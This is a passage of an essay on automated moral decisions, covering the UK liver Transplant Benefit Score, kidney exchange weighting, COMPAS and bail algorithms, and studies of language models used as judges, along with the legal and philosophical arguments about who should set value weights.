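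The classification depends on whether a malfunction would be dangerous. A program that protects equipment from overload is clearly a safety component. It is much less clear whether the term covers a program that works as intended and assigns every blackout to district A. A traditional relay probably falls outside the Act, because the Act's definition of AI requires a system to infer how to produce its outputs, and a relay only follows a rule that an engineer has set.

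The Act also exempts critical infrastructure from two provisions that protect people affected by high-risk systems. The first requires public bodies and some private ones to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they use most other kinds of high-risk system. The second generally lets people demand an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision that was based on its output and had a significant adverse effect on them. A household that an AI system selected for disconnection would therefore have no right under the Act to an explanation, although a household refused a loan by a credit-scoring system could ask for one.

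## Donor organs: a formula that ranks patients

Britain has fewer donated livers than patients who need one. In 2023 about 700 people were on the waiting list, and 69 had died the year before without getting a transplant, according to BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*. For many of these patients, a formula called the Transplant Benefit Score determines who gets the next offer. It ranks them by their needs and prospects, so each ranking is both a judgement about a person and a moral decision. A rule that let machines run equipment but not judge people would forbid the formula, though its critics mostly ask for a better one.

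### How the score works

Before 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, usually offered a liver to the transplant centre that covered the donor's hospital. The centre then chose the patient it judged to need a transplant most (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024, *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*).

The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes three goals the service considered for a new scheme. Allocating by need gives the liver to the sickest patient, allocating by utility gives it to the patient who would live longest with it, and allocating by benefit gives it to the patient who would gain the most life compared with having no transplant. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* describes simulations in which allocating by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and gave the population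 the most years of life. In March 2018, the service adopted benefit as its goal and began ranking patients nationally.

The score is a subtraction:

score = expected years alive with this liver − expected years alive without a transplant, counting only the next five years.

Statistical models estimate both terms from the records of past patients. Suppose a patient's chance of being alive falls steadily from 100% on the day of the transplant to 84% five years later. Her average chance over the period is 92%, so she can expect to live 0.92 × 5 = 4.6 of the five years. NHS Blood and Transplant's current policy, *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), bases the calculation on six characteristics of the donor and 16 of the patient, including age, blood-test results and tumour size. Because donors differ, a patient's score changes from one liver to the next.

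Other rules apply alongside the formula. Patients who will die very soon without a transplant come before everyone on the ordinary list. The program randomly assigns about a tenth of the livers that reach the ordinary list to patients with less common conditions, whom it ranks by waiting time. Surgeons may decline a liver for the named patient, but they may not give it to someone else on their own list. Doctors still choose who receives some livers, including those from donors who died when their heart stopped. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, the score put forward the recipient in roughly 2,400 of about 6,600 transplants between March 2018 and September 2025.

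Suppose there are two patients. Over the next five years, the younger would live 4.6 years with a transplant and 3.6 without, so she gains 1.0. The older would live 4.2 years with a transplant and 2.4 without, so he gains 1.8 and ranks first. Over a whole lifetime, the younger would live 35 more years with the transplant and 6 without, while the older would live 12 more with it and 3 without.

| Rule | Younger | Older | Who goes first |
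|---|---|---|---|
| Need: fewest years without a transplant | 3.6 | 2.4 | Older |
| Utility: most years with a transplant | 4.6 | 4.2 | Younger |
| Benefit over five years | 1.0 | 1.8 | Older |
| Benefit over a lifetime | 29 | 9 | Younger |

The younger patient could not win under the five-year rule even if surgery were certain to keep her alive for all five years. She would gain 5 − 3.6 = 1.4 years, which is still less than 1.8. Most of her potential gain would come after the five years, and the formula does not count it.

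### The criticism about age

In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues quote a patient group that objected to the five-year cap in 2015, three years before the scheme began. The group argued that the cap understated what young adults would gain, and that young adults had not yet had the chance to build careers and families.

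Later evidence supports the group. Before the scheme, patients aged 26 to 39 waited about 40 days longer on average than those over 60. By 2023 the gap had grown about fourfold, to 156 days, BBC News reported. Attia and colleagues (2024) modelled the effect of age on the score in *The Lancet Healthy Longevity*. They found that it predicted more benefit for older patients, even some not ill enough to qualify for the list, than for many younger patients with severe disease, according to a passage quoted in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease often diagnosed in young adults.

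A longer wait alone does not show that the score is unfair, because a patient who can safely wait may reasonably go later. The scheme moved livers from younger to older patients, and afterwards death rates on the waiting list became about equal across ages. Someone who thinks all patients have an equal claim not to die on the list could see this as an improvement. But at the same risk of death, a 30-year-old stands to lose more years of life than a 65-year-old. Waiting also does harm of its own, and the score takes no account of quality of life. One patient quoted in the charities' response, who had a transplant at 27, had planned suicide while on the list.

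Narayanan and colleagues also question whether the formula measures benefit. Most groups of patients can expect to live about 4.5 of the five years after a transplant, so the first term in the subtraction hardly varies, and the ranking depends almost entirely on the second term, how long each patient would live without a transplant. They argue that in practice the scheme mostly ranks patients by need, although its supporters had justified it as an improvement on need-based ranking.

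### The criticism about cancer

The complaint about cancer was about the models' predictions, which gave a patient with liver cancer longer survival without a transplant than an otherwise identical patient without cancer. The formula subtracts this figure from predicted survival with a transplant, so raising it lowers the patient's score. If a model wrongly raised the older patient's predicted survival without a transplant from 2.4 years to 3.4, his score would fall from 1.8 to 0.8, and he would rank below the younger patient.

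NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2020) records that the committee monitoring the scheme had raised concern about offers to patients with liver cancer. Narayanan and colleagues cite a finding that these patients rarely got livers through the score in its first three years. They suggest that the error arose because the developers built separate models for patients with and without cancer, from two sources of data. The cancer patients in those records may have been younger or otherwise healthier. Each model could look sensible by itself, and the fault appeared only when researchers ran the same patient through both.

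One reader commented beneath their essay that the matter is less simple, citing a letter in *The Lancet* by Raj and colleagues, who pointed out that young people with cancer often have more stable livers and may do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. More data could show how much of the pattern was real. The service updated the models in October 2022, and in May 2023 it removed inpatient status from the score for patients without cancer.

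### The service's reply and the review

Olive McGowan, the service's chief nurse, told BBC News that the priority must be to prevent deaths on the waiting list. Krishna Menon, president of the British Transplantation Society, added that any change favouring one group will disadvantage another. This is true while livers are scarce, but it applies equally to the change the service made in 2018.

Allen and colleagues reported that deaths on the waiting list fell under the scheme and that survival after transplant did not get worse. The longer record is less clear. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died on the list or became too ill to stay on it within a year of joining. Since then, the yearly figure has varied between 6% and 12%, according to the service's own review of the first ninety months. One-year survival after transplant has not changed significantly. It is hard to tell how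 much of any improvement is due to the formula, because the pandemic disrupted some of these years and national sharing began on the same day as the score.

In 2025 the service held a formal review. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to the draft report that September, describes the main recommendations. The reviewers wanted the score to centre on need, with measures of quality of life where possible. They also recommended that age no longer enter the calculation without adjustment, that patients be able to appeal against their priority, and that anyone concerned be able to calculate a score.

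A score centred on need would not by itself help the younger patient in the example, since she has 3.6 years without a transplant and the older man has 2.4. If Narayanan and colleagues are right that the current formula already mostly measures need, the ranking might barely change. PSC Support seems aware of this, and supports the new approach only if other factors adjust the score. The reform had not reached patients by the end of 2025. The policy that took effect that October kept the Transplant Benefit Score, including age as an input. In November, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025) reported that work on the likely impact of the recommendations was still under way.

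### Facts and values in the score

How long a patient will live with or without a liver transplant is a factual question. Doctors can compare a model's predictions with what happens and find its errors, including any in how it accounts for cancer. Whether need should come before benefit is a moral question, and people could disagree about it even if they knew exactly how long each patient would live. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* notes that specialists have not agreed whether allocation should take benefit into account at all.

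The five-year window is harder to classify. The developers chose five years because they had data for that long. NHS Blood and Transplant said in its announcement, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, that it expected the scheme to increase the years of life gained from transplants. Judged by that aim, the window is a measurement error, which longer records could reduce. But the service also wanted fewer deaths on the list, and a short window is sensible for that purpose. The choice between the two aims is moral. The window acts as a value weight, like the value of lost load in a blackout, because it counts a year of life fully within the first five years and not at all afterwards.

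Extending the forecast window would still involve a moral choice. A lifetime window would put most young adults ahead of most pensioners, which some people would call fair and others discriminatory. Forecasts for year 20 are also much less reliable than forecasts for year 3, so there is a case for giving distant years less weight, but hardly for ignoring them.

Age helps to predict survival, so taking it out of the formula would make the forecasts less accurate. The service would be changing its moral priorities by making its predictions worse. Narayanan and colleagues dislike this remedy, though they think it may be the easiest to defend in public. They also suggest keeping the predictions and adding a constraint on the age distribution of the people who get livers. This seems preferable, because anyone could then see the moral choice and argue about it.

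### Asking the public for the weights

If the weights cannot be measured, we might ask people for them. Freedman, Schaich Borg, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2020) tried this in *Adapting a kidney exchange algorithm to align with human values*. A kidney exchange serves patients who each have a willing donor with an incompatible kidney. If Ann's donor matches Bob and Bob's donor matches Ann, the pairs can swap. A program searches a large pool for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants. Several sets often tie, and the program then needs a way to pick one.

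The researchers first asked members of the public which characteristics ought to count. From the answers they chose three for the main experiment and gave each two values. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily, and had either no other major health problem or a skin cancer in remission. This gave eight kinds of patient and 28 possible pairs. Participants saw two patients at a time and chose which should get the only available kidney. On the whole, they favoured patients who were young, drank little and had no other major health problem.

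To turn the choices into weights, the team used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from the results of their matches. It gives each kind of patient a weight w, and assumes that

chance that people choose A over B = w(A) / (w(A) + w(B)).

For example, if 80% of people choose A over B, A's weight is four times B's. With 28 pairs, the answers will not be perfectly consistent, so the method finds the eight weights that fit them best overall.

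The revised program still looked for the largest number of transplants and used the weights only to break ties. In simulated exchanges, patients favoured by the weights got kidneys more often and the others less often. The change mostly affected patients who were hard to match, such as those with blood group O whose donors had another group. Patients who were easy to match tended to get a kidney under either version.

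The experiment shows that researchers can derive usable weights from ordinary people's choices, but it is less clear what those weights mean. If 80% of people would put A before B, they might all think A's claim is only slightly stronger, not four times as strong. Yet the program adds the weights together, so it would prefer two patients weighted 4 and 1 to two weighted 2 and 2, a choice nobody was asked about. The old way of breaking ties also had an advantage if it was close to random, because hard-to-match patients of every kind then had a similar chance. Under the new weights, an elderly heavy drinker loses almost every time.

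The participants were willing to mark patients down for drinking, which is a judgement about conduct. Narayanan and colleagues doubt that any official committee would want to set the size of such a penalty. Many people evidently do think it matters what patients deserve. The liver surgeon Nigel Heaton told BBC News that his younger patients had not brought on their disease through drinking, drugs or lifestyle. But a committee, unlike people answering a survey, would have to explain the penalty to the patient who bears it.

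### Conitzer's reasons for automating moral decisions

Vincent Conitzer co-authored this work and draws on it in *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?* He accepts that nobody has a precise and widely accepted mathematical theory of ethics, and that machines would have to learn from imperfect human judgements. He still gives seven reasons why people might automate some moral decisions, without claiming that these reasons outweigh the dangers in any particular case.

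The reason that applies most directly to kidneys is complex optimisation. A pool with just 20 independent choices between two swaps has 2²⁰ combinations, or more than a million, which is too many for a committee to compare. The committee needs a shortlist, and a program with no moral weights cannot ensure that the best options are on it. Conitzer therefore thinks that people cannot cleanly separate the moral reasoning from the search. He adds that they can limit the risk by comparing the program's answer with a human one.

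This is a good argument that the program must contain moral weights, but not that the program should choose them. People can fix the weights before the search begins, as they can with the pharmacy's w and a carbon price. However, a committee may not know what its weights imply until it sees the results, so it would probably have to adjust them several times.

Conitzer's argument from transparency applies to both livers and kidneys. A person who matches patients one by one may be biased without knowing it, or may take a bribe. Nobody can bribe a program, and auditors can test it on as many invented patients as they like. Conitzer concedes that programs can also be biased. He adds that letting doctors overrule the program freely could bring favouritism back, while forbidding overrides would leave nobody able to correct a bad decision. He suggests allowing an override only when a large majority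 of human judges agrees.

Another of Conitzer's reasons is speed. His example is a car facing an accident, when there is no time for a person to decide, as with the relays on a power grid. A transplant centre has 45 minutes to answer the offer of a liver, which is longer but hardly enough to debate the claims of everyone on a national list. Conitzer also cites scale, as with sensitive advertisements, where each choice is small but there are millions of them, and cost, as when a health helpline uses a program to decide which callers reach one of its few human staff. In both cases, he thinks people can check a sample of the decisions, and check more of them when more is at stake.

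He also argues that a program may predict consequences better than people can, for instance when it proposes a drug. This increases the risk if nobody can follow its reasons. Finally, people decide badly when tired, drunk or personally involved. A surgeon choosing between her own patient and a stranger in another city has a conflict of interest, which a national formula removes.

### Who may set the weights

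These reasons leave open who should decide how much an older patient's next five years count against a younger one's next forty, which the argument from legitimacy addresses. No evidence can show that five years is the right window, and reasonable people can disagree about it without being mistaken. Whatever the service chooses, some patients will wait longer and some will die, and they cannot opt out. According to the argument, value weights bind these patients only if people with the authority to set them have done so, have published them, and can revise them in response to good objections. A developer who picks five years because the data were available lacks that authority, and so does a program that learns its weights from past cases.

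The argument applies even if the weights are good. If a stranger broke into the service's computers and improved the ranking, patients could still object that she had no authority to change it. Under this argument, an authorised body may set a formula and leave a machine to apply it, whereas the argument that dignity requires a human judge would have a person decide each case.

The Transplant Benefit Score only partly meets these conditions. A public body adopted it on the advice of specialists, after discussions with patient groups. However, Narayanan and colleagues point out that a 2024 paper about the algorithm discusses the five-year cap as a limitation without mentioning that it lowers the priority of younger patients. The body can hardly have decided to lower their priority if it did not notice that the cap would do so. The list of inputs is public, but the charities say that the weight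 of each is unclear. When Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient with cystic fibrosis, asked how the score worked, the health service repeatedly told her that she would not understand. She eventually found a web calculator, built by a surgeon who had studied the score, and saw how much her age counted against her.

A defender of the score can reply that letting centres choose the patients was worse. Nobody could test whether a surgeon would have decided differently if the same patient were 30 years older, and two centres could treat the same patient differently without either noticing. Researchers could find the age bias in the formula, and can measure it to the day, because there is a formula to test. In *Automating Justice*, Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues (2022) make a similar point about software that helps committees decide who may use genetic data. They argue that uniform rules let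 applicants predict a refusal and give them something definite to appeal against. They still want people to keep control, and they want the values of the patients and families affected to be built into the system from the start.

The reply refutes the view that a doctor's choice is legitimate simply because a human makes it. But it supports only a published formula that people can contest, and patients could not readily contest this one. Discretion also has value, because centres still allocate some livers themselves, and doctors can use these to help people whom the score has passed over. PSC Support calls these livers a "lifeline" for some of its patients. But this help depends on which centre a patient attends, so it is a reasonable measure until the score is corrected, not a good substitute for correcting it.

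A survey like Freedman's would not supply the missing authority either. It records the preferences of a sample of people who have no mandate to rank patients and need not listen to those who would lose out. Its results could still inform a body that does have a mandate. Narayanan and colleagues want more than consultation on particular formulas. They think society should adopt this kind of utilitarian reasoning, if at all, through a democratic process and not because it is convenient to calculate.

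Such a process takes time, and patients die in the meantime. Narayanan and colleagues cite the American system for matching kidneys, where public participation exposed flaws that the developers had missed but took ten years, during which a much worse system stayed in use. It may therefore be better to adopt a reasonable formula early and revise it often. Britain adopted its formula early, but according to PSC Support, changes that the service's own advisers had agreed had still not been made after more than five years. The charity wants the redesign to include computer systems that allow such changes to be made promptly.

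## Bail and sentencing: being judged by a person

Criminal courts regularly have to predict what a defendant will do. At a bail hearing, usually soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. After a conviction, a judge decides the sentence. Many American judges see a risk score at one or both stages. Like the liver score, a program calculates it from the records of past cases. But patients don't have to deserve a liver under the British scheme, while most people think a sentence should be what the offender deserves.

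### What a risk score leaves open

A risk score estimates how likely someone is to do a specific thing within a set period, such as miss a court date before trial or commit another crime within two years. Researchers can check these estimates against what happens next.

A sentence also depends on desert, meaning how much punishment the offender's conduct and intentions warrant. It should also be proportionate, fitting the gravity of the offence and comparable to what others received for similar offences. A judge may also show mercy and impose less than the offender deserves, for example because the offender is dying.

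Suppose a 19-year-old with several convictions for shoplifting steals a jacket, and a 60-year-old with no criminal record kills his wife for her money. The thief has a 70% chance of committing another crime within two years, and the murderer has a 3% chance. If judges sentenced people by risk alone, the thief would spend longer in prison. Almost everyone would reject this, even if both predictions were exactly right.

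Someone who thinks the only purpose of punishment is to prevent harm could avoid this result by multiplying each risk by the seriousness of the likely crime, and by taking into account how much a sentence deters other people. But that requires a theory of punishment and a judgement about how much each harm counts, and the score provides neither. A common compromise, associated with the legal scholar Norval Morris, sets the highest and lowest acceptable sentences by what the offender deserves and uses risk to choose between them. The score can then affect the sentence, but only within limits that people have set on moral grounds.

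Bail depends more on prediction. In New York City, judges decide whether to detain defendants based on whether they expect them to miss court, as Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) explain in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*. However, a judge who knows the exact risk still has to decide how much risk justifies jail. Let r be the chance that a defendant will offend or abscond if released, C the harm if he does, and D the harm of jailing someone who would have caused no trouble. On a simple view, the judge should jail him when

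r × C > (1 − r) × D.

If a judge jails everyone with a risk above 20%, she is treating one mistaken release as four times as bad as one needless detention, because 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. If her threshold is 50%, she is treating them as equally bad. How bad one error is relative to the other is a value judgment, so we can't determine it from data alone, even data on how jail affects people's jobs and families.

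### COMPAS and the Loomis ruling

COMPAS is a commercial program that rates defendants' risk from 1 to 10, using their criminal records and answers to a questionnaire. Its maker, Equivant (formerly Northpointe), keeps the formula secret.

In 2013 Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied involvement, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. In sentencing him to six years in prison, the judge referred to a COMPAS report that rated him as high risk. Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not check the accuracy of a secret formula, that a score based on other people denied him an individual sentence, and that COMPAS improperly took his sex into account.

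The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal in July 2016. It allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores, but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Judges also had to have independent reasons for the sentence. The court ordered that any report containing the scores include a warning to judges about COMPAS's secret formula, its reliance on group data and doubts about how it treats minorities. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case the following year.

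The ruling broadly follows the distinction between predicting risk and deciding a sentence, but that distinction is hard to enforce. The court let judges use the score when considering whether an offender could be supervised safely outside prison, which is very close to using it to decide whether to imprison him. A judge may also not know how much the score has influenced her, even if she sincerely gives other reasons.

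Two months before the ruling, the news organisation ProPublica had published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. Its reporters compared the scores of more than 7,000 people with their criminal records over the next two years. COMPAS had rated 45% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of the white defendants who did not reoffend. The opposite error was more common for white defendants. COMPAS had rated 48% of the white defendants who reoffended as low risk, compared with 28% of the Black defendants who did.

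Northpointe replied that the scores meant the same thing for both groups. Among those with a medium or high score, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. ProPublica and Northpointe used the same data, and both sets of figures were correct.

### Why the two kinds of fairness conflict

ProPublica's complaint concerned error rates. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people labelled high risk among those who would not reoffend. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share labelled low risk among those who would. Northpointe's defence concerned the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of people labelled high risk who do reoffend. If p is the base rate, meaning the share of the whole group that reoffends, then

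FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this formula in 2017 to explain the dispute. It follows from the definitions, so it applies to predictions made by a program, a judge or a coin toss.

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people. The base rate is 0.5 in group A and 0.3 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
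|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Would reoffend, labelled high risk | 300 | 180 |
| Would not reoffend, labelled high risk | 200 | 120 |
| Would not reoffend, in total | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

In both groups, 60% of people labelled high-risk reoffend. But among people who would not reoffend, those in group A are more than twice as likely to get the label as those in group B.

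The designers could make the error rates equal by raising group B's false positive rate to 40% as well. The tool would then wrongly label 280 people in group B as high risk instead of 120. Of the 460 people in B labelled high risk, only 180 would reoffend, so the label would be right 39% of the time in B and 60% of the time in A. The designers could instead try to reduce A's false positive rate to 17%, but unless the tool became better at predicting who in A would reoffend, it would also miss more of those who would. As long as the base rates differ, the positive predictive value, false positive rate and false negative rate cannot all be equal across the groups unless the predictions are perfect or the tool labels nobody correctly as high risk.

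Each kind of fairness has a reasonable case. A judge needs "high risk" to mean the same thing for every defendant, or she will jail members of one group on weaker evidence. But a Black defendant who would have stayed out of trouble can fairly object that he was more likely to be labelled high risk than a white defendant who would also have stayed out of trouble.

Both measures also have faults. A group's false positive rate depends on who else is in the group. If the police started arresting many more people in group A who were obviously harmless, the group's false positive rate would fall, though nobody already in it would be treated differently. Researchers usually have to calculate predictive value from arrests or charges, which don't capture every crime. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a score could predict arrests equally well for both groups and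 still exaggerate how often Black people offend.

More data could correct the second fault, but the conflict would remain wherever groups' true rates of offending differed. Someone would still have to decide whether a label should mean the same thing in each group or innocent people in each group should run the same risk of getting it. That is a moral decision because it determines who is harmed by the tool's mistakes. The decision also depends on what courts do with the label. The difference between 40% and 17% would matter much less if "high risk" led to a text message before each court date than if it led to jail.

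### New York judges and a bail algorithm

An unfair tool can still be an improvement on judges. The best-known evidence that an algorithm could decide bail better comes from Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues' *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They used records of arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013, including more than 750,000 cases in which a judge had to decide whether to release the defendant. They trained a program on part of these data to predict who would miss court, using the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, and tested it on cases that were not used in training.

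The main difficulty is that nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have missed court if released. To get around this, the researchers used the fact that similar cases go to both lenient and strict judges. Suppose one judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a stricter judge releases 80. The researchers can take the lenient judge's 90 and have the program pick the ten it ranks as riskiest to be jailed instead. They know what happened to the remaining 80, because the lenient judge released them. If fewer of these 80 missed court than of the stricter judge's 80, the program chose better than the stricter judge did.

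In a further simulation, the program chose better than the judges. It could have reduced failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing failures to appear. Judges had released nearly half of the riskiest 1% of defendants, and most of those released then missed court. Kleinberg and colleagues also reported that the program could make these gains while reducing racial disparities in jailing. Leaving race out of the inputs would not guarantee that reduction, because past arrests can partly stand in for race.

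The percentages are less certain than the direction of the result. The simulation relied on guesses about what jailed defendants would have done, based on how similar people behaved after judges released them. If a judge jailed a defendant for making a threat in the courtroom, the data would not show the threat, and the program would look better than it was. No court put the program into use either, and judges might have ignored it if one had.

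Other research also suggests that many judges predict badly. The economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York judges make systematic mistakes about defendants' risk, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. A judge who jails more people than the program may care more about crime, so Rambachan looks for decisions that no consistent set of priorities could explain. This approach can miss judges who predict badly, so he has not shown that the other 80% predict well.

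### What happens when judges override a score

American courts generally give the judge the final decision, on the theory that she will notice what the algorithm missed. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tested this theory on bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city, where judges saw a recommendation to release or detain and often departed from it. The paper compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved if it had released the same share of defendants, so that a judge would not look worse merely because she was more lenient.

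On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct before trial by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Around 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by overriding at random.

Both sets of judges used the information available to the algorithm in much the same way, but they differed in how they used everything else. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the worse judges put more on race and other demographic factors. The worse judges also overreacted to irrelevant events. After hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they became much more likely to jail low-risk people. Far fewer of the better judges had worked in law enforcement, but their politics and experience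 were similar to the others', so a court could not easily identify them without measuring their results.

These findings support human review by some judges but are evidence against it for most. A court might let only judges with a good record override the algorithm, or teach the others what the good ones look at. Misconduct is a reasonable measure of success here because the law required these judges to base bail only on the risk of misconduct.

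A recommendation can also change decisions without improving anyone's prediction. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright thinks recommendations may change the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, if a defendant commits a crime after release, a judge who followed the recommendation can put some of the blame on it. This would look like automation bias, but the judge might be acting deliberately.

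A judge who overrides a risk score may be making a moral choice, even if it looks like a bad prediction. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, a study of felony sentencing in Virginia by the economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, found that judges gave longer sentences to people with higher risk scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores, but found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Part of the explanation was that judges were lenient towards young defendants, who have a high risk of reoffending. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, because young people seem less to blame. A researcher who measured only reoffending would record this leniency as an error.

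### Language models in the judge's role

A risk score only predicts, but a language model can read a case, give a verdict and write the reasons. Part of its appeal is consistency. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites several studies of irrelevant influences on judges, including a well-known one in which parole boards granted fewer requests as a session went on and more after a meal. Critics have pointed out that the order of cases was not random and that prisoners without lawyers tended to come just before the breaks, so the effect of hunger is probably smaller than it appears. But few people dispute that different judges give very different sentences for the same crime.

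*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' sentences and were closer to the judges' average. The study interprets this closeness as a sign of greater accuracy, but acknowledges that nobody knows the correct sentence.

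The result on consistency is more convincing than the one on accuracy. Suppose three judges give 2, 4 and 9 years, an average of 5, and a model always gives 6. The model is 1 year from that average, while the judges are a mean of 2.7 years from it. But if the just sentence is 3 years, the model is wrong by 3 years and the judges by a mean of 2.7. Closeness to the average is good evidence of accuracy only if the judges' mistakes cancel out, and they will not if most judges are too harsh. The models' advantage may also depend on the task. *Generative Gap Filling* reports that, on another set of legal questions, three models were about as far from the average human answer as a typical person was.

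In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had already decided. They varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions but sympathy did not, although it had influenced the human judges. In a lecture described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones*, Eric Posner said that law students also apply rules rigidly and asked whether anyone would want them as judges.

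Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar rigidity in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash largely ignored whether the outcome was just when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to do justice. People, including judges, weighed law and justice against each other. Asking the models to consider sympathy for the parties made them somewhat less rigid, but they remained much more rigid than people.

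Models also show bias. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested whether a person's prestige affected the models' judgements, and found a smaller effect than in humans. But the models were more likely than people to treat someone as more virtuous for having been a victim, and answers differed between models and between runs. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter* (2026) gave models the profiles of different jurors. The models then held on to early impressions, and ideology influenced their verdicts, both of which are familiar faults in people. A model's consistency therefore depends partly on its instructions, and whoever writes them has considerable power over the outcome.

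Competence is another problem, at least in the models researchers have tested. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for the Polish chamber that hears public procurement appeals. They averaged 72% for factual correctness but less than 40% for legal reasoning, and they cited provisions that did not exist. One examiner said an answer "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Companies have since released much stronger models, so these scores probably understate what a current one could do. Posner raises a separate doubt about whether a model's written reasons are the real basis of its decision.

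### Rules on AI in court

Current rules mostly keep the final decision with a judge. French law has gone further since 1978, forbidding courts to base a decision that involves assessing someone's conduct on automated processing meant to evaluate their personality. This is close to a legal version of the rule that lets machines run equipment but requires humans to judge people.

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they help judges interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. Its preamble states that a human must make the final decision. The duties for these systems now start on 2 December 2027. Since February 2025 the Act has banned AI systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The ban would probably not cover a tool that relies mainly on criminal records.

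Official guidance for judges in England and Wales makes them personally responsible for anything produced in their name. Since late 2025, California has required courts that allow generative AI to have a policy on it, covering matters such as confidentiality, bias and checking for errors. For judges deciding cases, the state only recommends a standard. Such rules establish who signs a decision but barely specify how carefully the judge must consider it. A judge who adopts a model's draft after a quick look could comply with most of them.

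### Bearing the moral weight

In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), the philosopher Christine Susienka argues that defendants lose something when a machine decides, even if it reaches the same conclusion as a human expert. Weizenbaum also objected to computers making judicial decisions, even correct ones, but Susienka gives a fuller account of what the defendant is owed.

Susienka starts from recognition respect, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect owed to people simply because they are human moral agents. When a person is sent to prison, respect requires both the right decision and someone who endorses it for this particular person, understands what it will do to his life, and takes responsibility for it. She calls this bearing the moral weight. In her view, an AI system cannot do this because it lacks self-consciousness, emotion and human vulnerability, and a clerk who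 reads out the system's answer does not do it either. A judge already owes respect to the defendants in her courtroom, so she fails in that duty if she hands the decision to an AI system.

Susienka thinks someone should bear the weight of a sentence even when it is correct. Her concern is therefore different from a responsibility gap, which arises when nobody can fairly be held responsible for a harm.

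The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's essay on computers and moral responsibility suggests an objection. It distinguishes original decisions, such as making a law, from derivative ones, which carry out an earlier decision. It classes judges' decisions as derivative, and would let computers make derivative decisions if a person accepts responsibility for them. Legislators could then accept responsibility for a computer's sentences. That may work for a fixed speeding fine. But if the law allows between two and ten years for a robbery, the legislators have not decided what this robber should get, so whoever chooses four years is making an original decision.

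Susienka also complains that a system would judge her by her postcode and by statistics about other people, when she deserves a judgement about her own case. This objection seems weaker, because a judge who thinks a defendant with a job is less likely to abscond also relies on what she knows about other people. But the judge can listen to the defendant and revise her view, whereas a risk score depends only on the inputs its designers chose.

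A greater difficulty is that many human judges don't bear the weight either. In 2018 a federal appeals court found that bail hearings for minor offences in Harris County, Texas, generally lasted seconds, and that officials told arrestees not to speak. Nobody in such a hearing considers what jail will mean for the defendant's life. Susienka's objection applies to these hearings as much as to a machine's decisions, so it supports a right to an attentive judge, for which having a human judge is necessary but far from sufficient.

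Machines might help by giving judges more time. In *Courts of Tomorrow* (2026), Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash describe an experiment in Pakistan, which has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people. They randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to receive an AI assistant with training in its use, the assistant with only general training, or no assistant. Judges used the assistant mainly to clarify legal points and help with drafting. Districts where a typical share of judges had both the assistant and training in its use resolved about 6.3% more cases a year, and appeals fell slightly. This is encouraging for people waiting for a hearing, but the study does not show that judges gave each defendant more attention.

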